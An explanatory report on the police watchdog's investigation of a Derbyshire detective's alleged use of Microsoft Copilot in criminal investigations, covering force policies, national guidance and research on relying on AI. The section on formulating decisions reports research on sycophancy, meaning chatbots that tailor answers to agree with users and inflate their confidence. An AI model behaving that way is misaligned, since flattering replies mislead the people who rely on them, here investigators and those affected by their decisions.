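# The police watchdog's investigation of a Derbyshire detective's use of AI

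## The investigation and the bodies involved

In August 2026 the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police complaints watchdog for England and Wales, began investigating a senior detective at Derbyshire Constabulary over the use of Microsoft Copilot in criminal investigations. Copilot is a generative AI assistant that writes text in response to typed instructions. The IOPC is treating the matter as possible gross misconduct, meaning a breach of police professional standards serious enough to justify dismissal. Neither the watchdog nor the force has publicly named the detective, and no finding had emerged by early December 2026.

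Another Derbyshire officer is under a separate criminal investigation over the alleged use of AI to create evidential material (the statements, summaries and other documents that form part of a criminal case).

### The allegations

TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026), which drew on a BBC report, describes allegations that the detective used Copilot to formulate policy decisions, assess and manage risk, and justify decisions during criminal investigations. The detective also allegedly entered sensitive operational and personal information about cases into the tool.

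In detective work, a "policy decision" is a choice about how to run a particular inquiry, rather than a force-wide rule. Examples include which lines to pursue, whom to treat as a suspect and when to make an arrest. The senior investigator writes down each main decision and the reasons for it in a decision record, also known as a policy file. "Risk" usually means the danger that somebody in the case will come to harm, such as a victim whose attacker is still at large. These allegations are therefore mainly about a senior detective's judgement, and only partly about paperwork.

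It is unclear how far Copilot allegedly took over that judgement. According to TechSpot's headline, the detective used it "to make decisions", but according to the article's opening, they used it to "help make decisions", which is a much weaker claim. "Justify" is also ambiguous, since it could mean asking Copilot to tidy up reasons the detective already held or to come up with reasons for a decision already taken.

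Derbyshire had approved Copilot for tasks such as drafting reports and summarising information, on conditions that barred operational, sensitive or personal data. The allegation about case information therefore depends on whether the detective entered such data, not on the quality of Copilot's answers.

### Derbyshire Constabulary, the IOPC and the national bodies

Derbyshire Constabulary polices the county of Derbyshire, including the city of Derby, in the English East Midlands. *A report into the effectiveness of integrity arrangements in Derbyshire Constabulary* (2025), by the police inspectorate HMICFRS, covers how the force upholds integrity among its officers and staff. It came out in January 2025, a few months before the force approved Copilot. Money is tight, and the force's leaders have said openly that they want AI to relieve the pressure. In September 2026, with the IOPC investigation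 already under way, the county's "policing boss" warned of the "global threat" from AI but said the force had no choice but to use it to meet demand (Bisknell, 2026, *Derbyshire Policing boss warns of the “global threat” from AI*).

National policy also supports police use of AI. A government factsheet, *Police use of artificial intelligence*, lists summarising case files, redacting documents and helping with disclosure as promising uses. (Disclosure is the prosecution's duty to give the defence material that could weaken the prosecution's case or help the defence.) According to the factsheet, officers could find key information in minutes rather than days. Using an AI assistant is therefore not unusual for a detective in 2026, and the investigation concerns what this detective allegedly did with one.

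The IOPC is independent of the police. It sets the standards for the complaints system and leaves forces to handle most complaints, but its own staff investigate the most serious and sensitive matters. It also covers specialist forces such as the British Transport Police and bodies such as the National Crime Agency. It says it examines why an incident happened as well as who was responsible, including training, management support and the culture of the organisation. This could matter in Derbyshire because the force gave its officers the tool. In a conduct case, the central question is whether the officer has a case to answer, according to the IOPC's *About our investigations*.

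The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) prosecutes criminal cases in England and Wales and decides on charges in serious ones. Its lawyers work from what the police send them, so the CPS also has to deal with any doubts about how an officer produced a file.

PoliceAI, the national centre for AI in policing, is the newest of these organisations. It is hosted by the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales. The centre originated in a government white paper of January 2026, which the law firm CMS covered in a briefing on AI in the public sector. It opened in June 2026 under an interim director, Alex Murray. The launch came in the same week that the other officer's case became public, according to *Derbyshire police officer investigated for using AI to create evidence*, a Sky News story on the website of the local radio station Vibe 107.6.

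### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Derbyshire Constabulary approves Copilot for its officers, with conditions |
| June 2026 | PoliceAI opens |
| 12 and 13 June 2026 | The other officer's case becomes public |
| 23 June 2026 | After an internal review, Derbyshire refers the detective's case to the IOPC |
| August 2026 | The IOPC begins its investigation of the detective |
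| By 25 August 2026 | Police forces in England and Wales receive instructions to pause some uses of generative AI |
| 13 October 2026 | The IOPC warns that officers risk "accidental" misconduct through AI |
| 22 October 2026 | The IOPC publishes its statement on the investigation |

The dates in the detective's case up to August come from TechSpot, which cites the BBC on the referral and the start of the investigation. The two October dates come from the IOPC's list of news items. Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026) reports the instruction to pause, which covered work such as preparing court statements.

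The IOPC is examining the detective's use of Copilot between May 2025, when the force approved the tool, and June 2026, when the force made the referral. Derbyshire officers were allowed to use Copilot for some tasks during all or nearly all of that period, and the dispute is over which tasks.

Derbyshire police voluntarily referred the detective's case to the watchdog eleven days after the other officer's case surfaced on 12 June. That case, also an alleged misuse of AI, could plausibly have prompted the force to look for others. But no public statement has linked the two, and the internal review of the detective's AI use may have started well before 12 June.

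The IOPC made its public statement four months later and had listed no further item on the case by 6 November. On 12 November, Thomas Drohan's TechRadar opinion piece, *AI misuse in policing is a warning for any organization*, still referred to an investigation into "alleged misuse".

### Two Derbyshire officers, often confused

The IOPC's investigation of the detective is disciplinary and concerns possible gross misconduct. On the day of the IOPC's statement, Cedar News' *Derbyshire Police Officer Investigated Over Alleged AI-Generated Evidence in England* (2026) reported that a Derbyshire officer was under criminal investigation over AI-created evidential material. This was true, but it was the June story about the other officer. Anyone who read it alongside the IOPC's announcement would have thought the watchdog had opened a criminal inquiry into the detective for faking evidence.

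Derbyshire Constabulary launched a criminal investigation into an allegation of perverting the course of justice and is working with the CPS, according to Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026). The Press Association carried the story on 13 June and credited the Financial Times (Murphy-Johns, *Police officer being investigated ‘for using AI to create evidential material’*, 2026). An entry in the OECD's international database of AI incidents, *Police Officer Investigated for AI-Fabricated Evidence in Criminal Cases* (2026), is dated 12 June. The entry is AI-written, and its title makes a stronger claim than Derbyshire's statement, which referred to an officer allegedly using AI to "create" evidential material and did not use the word "fabricated".

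The two cases are easy to confuse, partly because Police Professional also described the other officer as "a Derbyshire detective" in August, so the word "detective" in a news story doesn't identify the case. Mentions of Copilot, the IOPC or "gross misconduct" point to the detective's case, while mentions of perverting the course of justice or convictions under review point to the other officer's.

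### What Copilot is and how it produces text

Police definitions of artificial intelligence tend to be broad. Surrey Police's *Artificial intelligence policy*, for example, covers any machine that "learns, generalises, or infers meaning from input", including software that checks whether a video contains sexual activity with a child. Such software sorts existing material, whereas generative AI produces new material.

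Copilot is Microsoft's AI assistant, and police forces can get it through the Microsoft 365 agreements that already supply their email and word processing. The user types an instruction, known as a prompt, and Copilot replies in fluent prose. It can shorten a long document, draft an email or, if asked, set out options for a difficult decision and recommend one.

Copilot uses a large language model. Developers build such a model by having a program repeatedly predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. Each time, the program adjusts billions of internal numbers to make its next prediction slightly better. Further training steers the model towards answers that people find useful. When a user enters a prompt, the model calculates how likely each possible word or word fragment is to come next. It picks one of the likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation with the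 longer text until the answer is complete. Copilot can also give the model extra material to use in its answer, such as the user's own documents or web search results.

If an officer describes a domestic abuse case to an AI model in a few lines and asks how great the risk to the victim is, the model will produce an assessment that probably looks sensible. That assessment is based only on the officer's description and patterns learned in training. If the officer left out that the suspect still has a key to the house, the model lacks that information, and its reply may or may not request it.

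The same process explains hallucination, the usual term for a plausible but false statement from generative AI. Training makes a model more likely to produce text that looks right. For well-documented facts, such text is nearly always true. Where the model has little information, it can produce an invented name, date or court case that fits the sentence. Readers cannot identify the error from the wording, because the model generates invented details in the same way as true ones. Supplying the model with reliable documents makes hallucination rarer but does not rule it out.

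Before either Derbyshire case, West Midlands Police made a notorious error involving AI. Its intelligence on supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv included a fictitious past match against West Ham, generated by Copilot. Police Professional recalled the error in its June report on the other officer.

In Utah, AI software that drafts police reports from recorded audio produced one saying that an officer had turned into a frog, TechSpot reported. *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background, so this was hardly a hallucination in the strict sense, since the software was working from sounds on the recording. A person noticed the error before anyone submitted the report. The football match was the more dangerous error because it was plausible, and a tired reader is much more likely to miss a false detail they would expect to see than an absurd one.

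The published allegations against the detective concern the use of Copilot, and none of them is that it hallucinated. The complaint could succeed even if every sentence Copilot wrote was accurate.

### How much is public

The IOPC's statement of 22 October is titled "IOPC investigating officer's use of AI in criminal investigations". The title does not give the officer's rank or mention Copilot. TechSpot quoted Emily Barry, the IOPC's director of engagement, as calling the allegations serious and saying it was right to investigate them thoroughly and independently. She was describing how serious the detective's conduct would be if the allegations were true, not how strong the evidence is. The detective has also received a gross misconduct notice, which tells an officer what the allegation is and how serious it would be if proved, but does not assess the evidence.

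Other details come only from press reports. *Senior UK Police Detective Investigated for Using AI to Maintain Case Records*, an undated Daily News summary of earlier news reports, describes the detective as a detective chief inspector, a rank between detective inspector and detective superintendent. TechSpot described the detective only as "senior". The rank is plausible, since officers at that level often lead serious investigations, but it is best treated as unconfirmed.

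Daily News also described the case as one about using AI to maintain "case decision records", which fits the allegation about justifying decisions. Text in a decision record becomes part of the official account of why the police acted as they did, which defence lawyers can search for flaws at trial, while text that stays in a chat window may influence only the person reading it. TechSpot's list of allegations leaves open whether Copilot's output was entered in decision records.

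The main details missing from the public record are which investigations the detective allegedly used Copilot in, how many there were, what crimes they concerned and whether any ended in a conviction. No one has published the prompts or Copilot's replies, so the public cannot tell whether the alleged use was limited to help with phrasing or included asking what to do next and doing it. The public also does not know whose personal information allegedly went into the tool, or whether any decision would have been different without it.

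The detective's account is also missing. The detective may deny that the events happened, or accept that they did and argue that the force's conditions allowed their actions.

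## What officers were allowed to do with Copilot

According to TechSpot, Derbyshire officers could use Copilot for work such as drafting and summarising, but had to keep operational, sensitive and personal data out of it. Almost everything publicly known about the rules comes from that short description. The force does not appear to have published the policy, so outsiders can't check whether it defined "operational", gave examples or named someone officers could ask if they were unsure.

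### The conditions applied to ordinary police work

A sergeant who wants Copilot to tidy a note on a new booking system before a training day can paste it in, because the note describes no case or suspect. Strictly, the sergeant should first remove their own name and phone number, which are personal data. Few officers would bother, and a force would be unlikely to discipline anyone for it. But officers who sensibly ignore the rule in minor cases also have to decide for themselves which cases are minor.

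Summarising is an approved task, but a detective who needs a one-page version of a burglary suspect's forty-page interview transcript for a colleague has to write it without Copilot. The transcript contains the suspect's name, address and account of the night, which makes it both personal and operational. Deleting the name wouldn't help, because the interview would still be part of a live investigation. Most of what detectives read at work comes from cases, so they could use Copilot to summarise very little beyond material such as new legislation, published research and force policies.

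The conditions are harder to apply to a risk assessment. A detective might fear for a woman whose former partner has threatened her. Pasting her history into Copilot would plainly break the conditions, but asking for a blank template or the usual warning signs of stalking would not, because the prompt would contain nothing about the case. It is less clear whether the detective could write that a man on bail for assault knows where his former partner lives, and ask how serious the danger to her is. That prompt gives no names or places and could describe hundreds of cases, but it describes a real one, and the detective may act on the answer. One careful officer could call it operational and another a general question, and the reported wording of the conditions wouldn't settle the matter.

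The reported conditions restricted what officers could type into Copilot but did not cover how far they could rely on its output. According to TechSpot's subheading, the force approved Copilot for paperwork "but not for making investigative decisions", yet the article describes no explicit ban on using it for decisions. If the force gave officers a closed list of tasks, anything not on the list was prohibited. If drafting and summarising were only examples, a detective could argue that talking through options was a similar kind of help. The allegations about policy decisions and risk depend on which of these applied much more than the allegation about case data does.

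Some versions of Copilot can use data that an officer has not "entered". Kent Police (2026) describes more than one version in a published procedure for its staff. The basic version, Copilot Chat, works from the web and from documents that the user attaches. With a full licence, Copilot can also search the emails, files and messages that the user has permission to open. An officer with a full licence could therefore ask for a summary of last week's emails about a case without typing or attaching any facts about it. It is not publicly known which version Derbyshire's officers had.

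### Where other forces drew the line

Kent regulates the same product differently. Its procedure, dated 20 January 2026, allows officers to run case material through Copilot, for example to turn a series of witness statements into a timeline for a briefing, or to search evidence and intelligence for patterns and possible lines of enquiry. Officers must check the results and keep any material that the disclosure rules cover. They may not use Copilot to write a witness statement or any of the standard forms in a prosecution file, or even to improve the wording of one.

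Kent therefore mainly restricts the documents officers can produce with Copilot, while Derbyshire restricted the information they could enter. Derbyshire officers could not enter the burglary interview, but a Kent detective could probably use Copilot to summarise it for a briefing, provided the summary stayed out of the case file. Some of what the Derbyshire detective allegedly did with case information might have been routine in Kent.

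That is no defence, because officers have to follow the rules of their own force. Kent applies this even to staff in teams shared with other forces, so two detectives in the same team could be working under opposite rules. Still, the difference between forces' rules weakens any suggestion that every competent detective knows to keep case material away from Copilot.

Some forces also gave officers a way to resolve doubts. Kent's procedure includes a table of common tasks, each marked yes or no. British Transport Police said in a 2025 freedom of information response that its policy requires staff to get authorisation from an internal board for any novel use of AI. This helps unsure officers only if they recognise that the use is novel.

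Derbyshire had conditions in place from the day it approved Copilot, whatever their faults. They came eight months before Kent's procedure. Avon and Somerset Police put guidance on Copilot Chat on its intranet in August 2025. Its acceptable-use policy, which was still a draft when the force answered an earlier information request, dates from January 2026.

### The national rules by date

Each chief constable decides whether and how their force uses AI, so national bodies mostly advise. Much of the national activity came at the very end of the period the IOPC is examining (May 2025 to June 2026) or after it.

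| Date | National rule or event | Did it apply in the period under investigation? |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2024 | Police chiefs' principles for using AI | Yes, throughout |
| By December 2025 | College of Policing guidance on governing AI | Yes, for at least the last six months |
| By January 2026 | CPS guidance against using Copilot on evidential material, as Kent Police described it | Yes, for at least the last five months |
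| 8 June 2026 | Reports that Alex Murray had asked forces to stop using commercial AI for some criminal justice work | Only for the last few weeks |
| 10 June 2026 | Launch of PoliceAI | Only for the last few weeks |
| 25 August 2026 | College of Policing course on Copilot | No |

The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the work of chief constables, had set out its AI principles before Derbyshire approved Copilot. Surrey Police cited them in a policy numbered 2024. The government's factsheet, *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)*, describes similar expectations. Forces should use AI lawfully, ethically and transparently, assess the software robustly before using it, make clear who is accountable for the use of its output, and have "clear operating procedures" describing appropriate use. These expectations fall mainly on the people running a force, so a detective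 deciding whether to paste in a transcript would need the operating procedures themselves.

The College of Policing's *Governance* guidance, which was in place by December 2025, is likewise for people introducing an AI system. It calls independent scrutiny vital but makes it advisory, and leaves the final decision with the chief constable.

By January 2026, Kent's procedure had a more specific restriction, barring the use of Copilot to create or enhance anything in the "evidential chain" because of CPS guidance. Consultation with the CPS was continuing, according to the procedure, and more clarity was to follow. Prosecutors had therefore taken a position on evidential material well before the Derbyshire cases became public, although it is unclear how many Derbyshire officers knew about it.

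Murray, who had led the police chiefs' work on AI before moving to PoliceAI, then asked forces to hold off until someone had properly assessed the commercial tools. Reports of his request appeared on 8 June 2026, four days before the other officer's case became public. Police Professional discussed the two together in August, which makes the request look like a response to events in Derbyshire. Murray may have known about the case privately, but his stated concern was wider, that forces were using general-purpose software where accuracy mattered and each statement had to be traceable to its source.

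"All forces have got a good policy on the use of Copilot," he said, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements*. He added that every policy would tell officers to check everything Copilot produced. That instruction addresses false output, but it doesn't stop officers from entering victims' details.

PoliceAI opened two days after those reports. The factsheet, published the day before the opening, presents the use of Copilot as less settled than Murray did. It lists "full exploration of Copilot capability" among the centre's first-year tasks, along with setting up suitable governance and safeguards. Derbyshire's officers had already had Copilot for thirteen months. PoliceAI will test products, publish guidance and keep a public register of the AI that forces use, including the risks of each tool and how forces reduce them. Chief officers, not PoliceAI, remain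 responsible for deciding whether their force should use a particular tool and for operational decisions based on what it produces.

National training in Copilot began on 25 August, two months after Derbyshire referred the detective to the IOPC. The online course takes about ten minutes, according to the College of Policing's *National training for responsible use of generative AI* (2026), and its slogan is "Use. Check. Own." Officers learn that Copilot's answers can be wrong, incomplete, outdated or biased, and that they remain accountable for anything they generate with it. They must not use it to create, review or edit material that forms part of the evidential process unless their force has specifically approved that use.

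The College's wording on evidence is stricter than Kent's in that it covers reviewing as well as writing. Kent lets officers use Copilot to review witness statements for a timeline, reasoning that this does not alter the evidence. Whether the national course allows this depends on what counts as reviewing "material that forms part of the evidential process", and on whether Kent's procedure amounts to specific approval.

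The course accepts that AI can support decision making, provided it does not replace professional judgement, which is more permissive than coverage of the Derbyshire case might suggest. The detective could not have relied on the course, which did not yet exist, and it would not have overridden Derbyshire's ban on entering case data. But it shows that the national bodies do not regard consulting Copilot about a decision as improper in itself.

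### The invented football match

By the time Murray made his request, West Midlands Police had already shown what could go wrong by relying on Copilot's fictitious West Ham match. In November 2025 Maccabi Tel Aviv was due to play Aston Villa in Birmingham, and the force supported keeping Maccabi's supporters away. It cited disorder at the invented match in its advice to the local safety advisory group, the body that considers the safety of large events, and the ban went ahead. (Police Professional's August article wrongly gives the impression that the invented fixture was also against Aston Villa.)

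Anyone could have found the mistake in a minute or two by looking up West Ham's past fixtures, but evidently nobody did. Craig Guildford, the chief constable, then wrongly told MPs that the force had found the match through a Google search, unaware that his staff had used generative AI in a document of national importance. He corrected himself in January 2026 after learning that the source was Copilot.

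Guildford apologised and then retired. A headline carried by FeedBagel's *Derbyshire police officer investigated for allegedly using AI to fabricate evidence* links his retirement directly to the hallucination, which oversimplifies a little. The chief inspector of constabulary, Sir Andy Cooke, also found that confirmation bias had affected the force's work, as it had looked for evidence to support the ban it already favoured. That probably helps explain why the force didn't catch the false match, since people are less inclined to check a fact that supports what they already want to do.

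Derbyshire's conditions would not have prevented this error, because an officer could ask about a football club's past matches without entering personal data or revealing anything sensitive about the police operation. Keeping case information out of Copilot protects the people in the case but doesn't make Copilot's answers more reliable. Officers need to check those answers, and Derbyshire may well have required this too, since Murray believed that every force did.

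The affair also made it harder for a senior detective to claim not to have known that Copilot could produce fabricated information. In May 2025 an officer might have had only a vague idea of this. That excuse was much weaker from January 2026, because a chief constable had just left after a scandal involving such a fabrication. The period under IOPC investigation includes several months before and after that date.

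### The pressure to use AI

While these warnings accumulated, the government was pressing forces to use more AI, mainly to save time. *Crime and Policing Bill* (Katz, 2026), a letter from a government whip to a fellow member of the House of Lords, credited AI-supported tools with over £42 million in "opportunity savings", a term that usually means the value of time freed up rather than cash saved. One transcription tool had saved an estimated 33,000 investigator hours, roughly what twenty full-time officers work in a year. Redaction software, which removes sensitive details from video, sometimes cut the time required by up to 60%. The factsheet estimates that redaction tools and better processes could save the equivalent of 550 full-time staff a year if every force in England and Wales adopted them.

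Neither document explains how the government reached these numbers. More importantly for Derbyshire, none of them is for Copilot. Transcription and redaction are narrow jobs, and a person can compare the result with the recording. Copilot will attempt almost anything an officer types, and checking its work can take as long as doing the job. An officer who wants to be certain that a one-page summary of a forty-page interview leaves out nothing important has to read all forty pages. Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer at Cardiff Metropolitan University, said in Police Professional that independent checking uses up some of the time AI saves, though it may be necessary in criminal justice. He added that reading an AI-written document and finding it reasonable is no substitute for comparing it with the underlying evidence.

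PoliceAI's first-year priorities nevertheless include AI assistants for preparing case files and for disclosure. Police Professional reported that pilots of tools to prepare and quality-check case files would begin in 2026, with a national rollout planned for 2027. Murray asked for a pause on untested commercial products, but he continued to support AI for jobs such as analysing CCTV footage and sifting large quantities of digital evidence. The distinction between a specialist tool tested on police work and the general assistant that comes with an officer's email is sound. It may be less obvious to a detective with a backlog who keeps hearing that AI will soon prepare case files and already has an assistant on screen that offers to prepare them.

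Katz's letter describes PoliceAI's work and then gives the funding for "this programme" as £115 million, which could be mistaken for the new centre's budget. According to the factsheet, the £115 million covers a range of projects over three years, including PoliceAI, redaction software, help with non-emergency calls, the automation of routine data tasks and 40 new live facial recognition units. A further £26 million for a national facial recognition system brings the total to £141 million. The factsheet gives no separate figure for PoliceAI, and the government was still finalising the centre's funding when it was published.

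Derbyshire police also face local pressure to use AI. The "policing boss" in Bisknell's September story is the county's police and crime commissioner, the elected official the chief constable answers to. If the force really has no choice about using AI, as the commissioner said, its leaders have even more reason to make sure officers know how to use it safely.

### Individual and institutional responsibility

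The case for holding the detective to the written conditions is strongest on case data. A ban on entering personal or operational information is short and mostly self-explanatory. Detectives handle confidential material throughout their careers, and a senior one would normally expect junior colleagues to follow such rules. No force can supervise every prompt, so it has to be able to rely on officers to follow the terms they accepted. Kent's procedure and the national course both make users responsible for what they do with Copilot. Ten minutes of training would probably not have taught an experienced investigator anything new about how sensitive a victim's details are.

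The opposing argument is that forces gave thousands of busy people a powerful general-purpose tool and relied on a few sentences of policy to govern its use. The best evidence for this comes from a different force, Avon and Somerset Police, which was asked about its generative AI tools in April 2026. It had written guidance and training, but none of the training was mandatory. According to the force's *Policies and training on the use of Generative AI Tools* (2026), it had no record of how many people had completed the training or how many had access to the tools. It kept no central count of AI errors, had no system that could find them all, and had never audited its use of generative AI. Its policy required officers to verify Copilot's output, but the force had little means of knowing whether they did.

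This shows that a force could have a sensible policy but do very little to put it into practice. It proves nothing about Derbyshire, whose training records and technical controls are not public. Dorset Police reported no disciplinary proceedings over the misuse of AI between January 2023 and the end of May 2026. Perhaps nobody there misused it, but a force that rarely checks would report the same figure. Officers who never hear of anyone getting into trouble may conclude that the rules are not very serious.

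Derbyshire eventually carried out an internal review, which led to the referral. This counts in the force's favour. But the period covered by the IOPC's investigation begins in the month the force approved Copilot, so if the alleged misuse started early, it may have gone on for about a year before anyone stopped it.

If the detective knew the conditions and typed in victims' or suspects' details anyway, poor training would be a weak excuse. The institutional argument is stronger for the allegations about policy decisions and risk, because the reported conditions do not clearly prohibit asking Copilot for advice, and the national course now teaches that AI can support decisions. On those allegations, the detective could reasonably ask what the force had told its officers about relying on Copilot's answers. Much would also depend on whether supervisors knew about the practice and whether colleagues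 were doing the same.

The detective and the force could both be at fault. In the West Midlands, the most prominent person to lose his job was the chief constable, who had not typed the Copilot prompt himself. In Derbyshire, the only person known to be facing possible dismissal over Copilot is the detective who allegedly used it.

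## Using Copilot to make and justify decisions in a criminal investigation

A senior detective can take advice from almost anyone, including a deputy, a prosecutor or a forensic scientist. The detective is still responsible for the decision and must be able to explain it, sometimes years later and to people who know it turned out badly. The alleged use of Copilot to formulate decisions, assess risk and justify choices matters mainly because of this duty to explain.

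### What a decision record is for

The senior investigating officer (SIO) leads a major inquiry and keeps its decision record. In *The Recording of Investigative Policy Decisions and Maintenance of Investigative Policy Logs*, Surrey Police and Sussex Police expect SIOs to open a decision record for every homicide, attempted murder, child rape, life-threatening assault or organised crime investigation, and whenever someone faces a significant threat of harm. For everyday offences, investigators usually put their reasons in the crime report, according to the College of Policing's *Managing effective investigations* (2013).

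*SIO Defendable Decisions*, a short guide by Mark Butler, a Cambridgeshire detective inspector, suggests that each entry should at least state the decision and show that the SIO made it. The entry should also give reasons that would let somebody else understand the decision, or let the SIO remember it if challenged, and have a time stamp that will withstand scrutiny. In a serious case, a good entry would also give the information the SIO had, the options, and why the SIO rejected the others. Surrey and Sussex describe the reasons for not pursuing a line of enquiry as critical. When an investigation fails, people often want to know why the police didn't do something.

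The time stamp matters because anyone can think of a sensible reason for a decision once they know how it turned out. In Surrey and Sussex, the case management software dates and locks each entry, and SIOs must not keep the record in a format they could edit later. According to Butler, there is no national standard for how SIOs record their decisions, and some elsewhere use Word documents, emails to themselves or pen and paper.

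The investigation team works from the record. Anyone who takes over as SIO or reviews the investigation reads it too. Police may use it to answer questions from a victim or a bereaved family, and it can matter to the defence. These readers were not there when the SIO made the decision. Butler describes the purpose of an entry as "putting a future person in your shoes at that time".

### The National Decision Model

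The National Decision Model (NDM) gives police officers in England and Wales a standard sequence for reaching a decision and explaining it afterwards. The College of Policing's *National decision model* divides it into six elements, with questions for each. The table paraphrases some of these questions.

| Element | Questions for the officer |
|---|---|
| Code of Ethics | Could I explain this decision to the public? |
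| Information | What do I know, and what do I not know? |
| Assessment | How likely is harm, how serious would it be, and must I act now? |
| Powers and policy | Which laws, police powers and local policies apply? |
| Options | What could I do, and which choice carries the lowest risk of harm? |
| Action and review | Who needs to know, what should I record, and did it work? |

The Code of Ethics is at the centre of the NDM, and officers are supposed to keep it in mind throughout. They revisit the other elements as the situation changes. The model has no scoring system, so two careful officers could answer every question honestly and still disagree about whether to make an arrest.

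Under national principles that Butler cites, chief officers should judge a risky decision by how well it was made, not by its outcome. The College of Policing says that an officer who decided reasonably deserves support even if things went wrong. This approach only works if the record truthfully shows how the officer decided.

The NDM also covers the decision to use Copilot, since officers are meant to consider whether local policies apply. An officer who followed the model properly would consider Derbyshire's conditions. The College adds that acting outside policy may be reasonable where there is a good rationale. The detective could try to rely on that, but the argument would be weak unless they had considered the conditions at the time and could show it.

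Decision records had problems before generative AI. Dando and Ormerod (2017) analysed records kept by senior detectives in British forces and found that they had significant limitations as an aid to decision making. Experienced and less experienced officers also differed in how they used the records to generate and test hypotheses. Any comparison with Copilot should therefore use the records detectives actually write, some of which contain little detail.

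### Formulating a decision

A detective who wanted help with a decision would type a summary of the case and ask what to do. Copilot would probably give several options, the advantages and drawbacks of each, and perhaps a recommendation.

Suppose a detective is investigating a house fire that might be arson. The detective's summary mentions the owner's debts and a recent increase in the insurance because they seem important, but leaves out an electrician's visit the day before because it doesn't. Copilot's options will then mostly concern the owner. The detective may take this as support for suspecting the owner, although that suspicion had already shaped the summary. Copilot could also invent something, such as a legal power, but a detective would have a decent chance of catching that, whereas the omission of the electrician's visit is harder to notice.

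A first draft from Copilot can also narrow the options a detective considers, because picking one of four listed options is easier than thinking of a fifth. The College of Policing's list of risks in an investigation includes focusing too narrowly and failing to consider all the available hypotheses.

Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, studied how this affects people trying to discover the truth. They recruited 557 people online, showed them the numbers 2, 4 and 6, and asked them to work out the rule behind the sequence. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people given this kind of puzzle tend to guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. In each of three rounds, participants told a chatbot their guess and how confident they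 were, then received another sequence that fitted the rule.

The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. When it had no instructions about which sequences to show, 5.9% of participants found the rule. When the sequences came from a fixed random list, regardless of what the participant had guessed, 29.5% found it. When the chatbot was told to choose sequences that contradicted the guess, 14.1% did. The chatbot without instructions also raised people's confidence about as much as one told to agree with them.

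Batista and Griffiths explain this with probability theory. Suppose a person believes hypothesis *h*. With enough examples from an unbiased source, drawn from the real world, the person moves towards the truth. A sycophantic source instead supplies examples that would be likely if *h* were true, and someone who mistakes these for independent evidence becomes steadily surer of *h*. Under the paper's assumptions, the average probability that a large group of such people gives to each hypothesis does not change during their conversations, so the group gets no closer to the truth.

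The experiment was a five-minute number puzzle that paid $1.10, so its percentages can't be applied to a murder inquiry. Detectives also get evidence from witnesses and cameras, which doesn't change to suit their theory. But the probability argument applies even to a perfectly rational person, who would still go wrong by treating the replies as independent evidence. A senior detective would avoid this mistake if they understood that Copilot was largely working from their own summary, but might make it if they thought of Copilot as a second opinion.

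Under the College's guidance on expert advisers, a detective who consults an expert should provide the necessary material, respect the expert's independence and not press for a particular answer. A detective using Copilot can easily press for one by rewording the prompt until it produces a reply they prefer, and the decision record may mention only the last reply.

### Assessing risk

For a risk assessment, the prompt would describe the people involved, any threats and the suspect's history. The reply might rate the danger as high, medium or low and suggest ways to reduce it, such as moving a witness or increasing patrols.

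Leaving any fact out of the prompt can be dangerous here. Copilot also cannot judge how frightened the victim sounded on the telephone. A colleague who had met her might object to a "medium" grade straight away.

An English trial shows what invented facts can look like in this kind of work. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence*, studied ADA, a tool at Hertfordshire Constabulary that drafted witness statements and related documents from the audio of video interviews with domestic abuse victims. They interviewed users, checked the developers' error log and compared the writing in 14 AI statements with that in eight written by officers.

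According to the error log, one draft said that a man had "a known history of violence", which nobody had mentioned in the interview. Another invented clear weather and an unobstructed view. Neither detail would look odd in a police document. An invented history of violence could make a suspect seem more dangerous than the evidence showed, and an invented reassurance could make a suspect seem less dangerous. The evaluation covered only the first version of ADA. Such errors became easier to prevent as the trial went on, but the officers said omissions remained common.

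ADA put information into a suitable form, and an officer made the final assessment of how much danger a victim was in. ADA was not supposed to make that decision. One user told the evaluators that allowing the AI to make decisions or suggestions would be ethically wrong. The Derbyshire detective is alleged to have used a general-purpose assistant for more than ADA was designed to do.

A fluent assessment can also hide how little anyone knows. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants in total. Each participant faced six difficult questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong, so that following its advice was usually a mistake.

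In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could consult it. In the second, a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the third, the researchers also measured confidence, and they paid some participants ten cents for each correct answer and deducted ten cents for each wrong one. Without money at stake, access to AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76. With money at stake, people consulted the AI less often and got more answers right, but those with access to it still declined only 2% of the time. The results were similar in a later experiment where the advice appeared automatically.

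The fall in accuracy can't be used to estimate how often Copilot is wrong, because the researchers deliberately set the AI up to fail. Several stronger models often answered most of the questions correctly. The effect on a senior officer would probably be smaller, because the participants were not experts and a detective has far more to lose than ten cents. The finding about "I don't know" is still worrying for risk assessment. The NDM includes the question "What do I not know?", and in a stalking case the right answer may be that the police don't know where the suspect is sleeping and should find out before they grade the risk.

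### Justifying a decision

How serious it is to use Copilot to justify a decision depends largely on when the detective uses it. A detective who asks for options before deciding still has to choose and write down the reasons. One who has already written down their reasons may only want help with the grammar. The most troubling use is to decide first and then ask Copilot why the decision was right.

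Polishing a note is fairly safe if the original is kept. A detective might type that a witness is "stopping at her sister's" and get back that she has "moved to a place of safety". The new wording sounds more official, but it also implies that the sister's house is safe, which nobody has checked. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird found a similar change in an account of a suicide attempt. The officer wrote that a man knocked the phone out of the victim's hand as she called 999, but in the AI version he took the phone and disconnected the call. A reviewer can spot such differences by comparing the polished note with the original.

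When a detective asks Copilot for reasons after making a decision, the prompt may contain little more than the decision. The reply then consists of reasons an officer in that position might have had. Some may match what the detective was thinking, but a reader can't tell which from the text.

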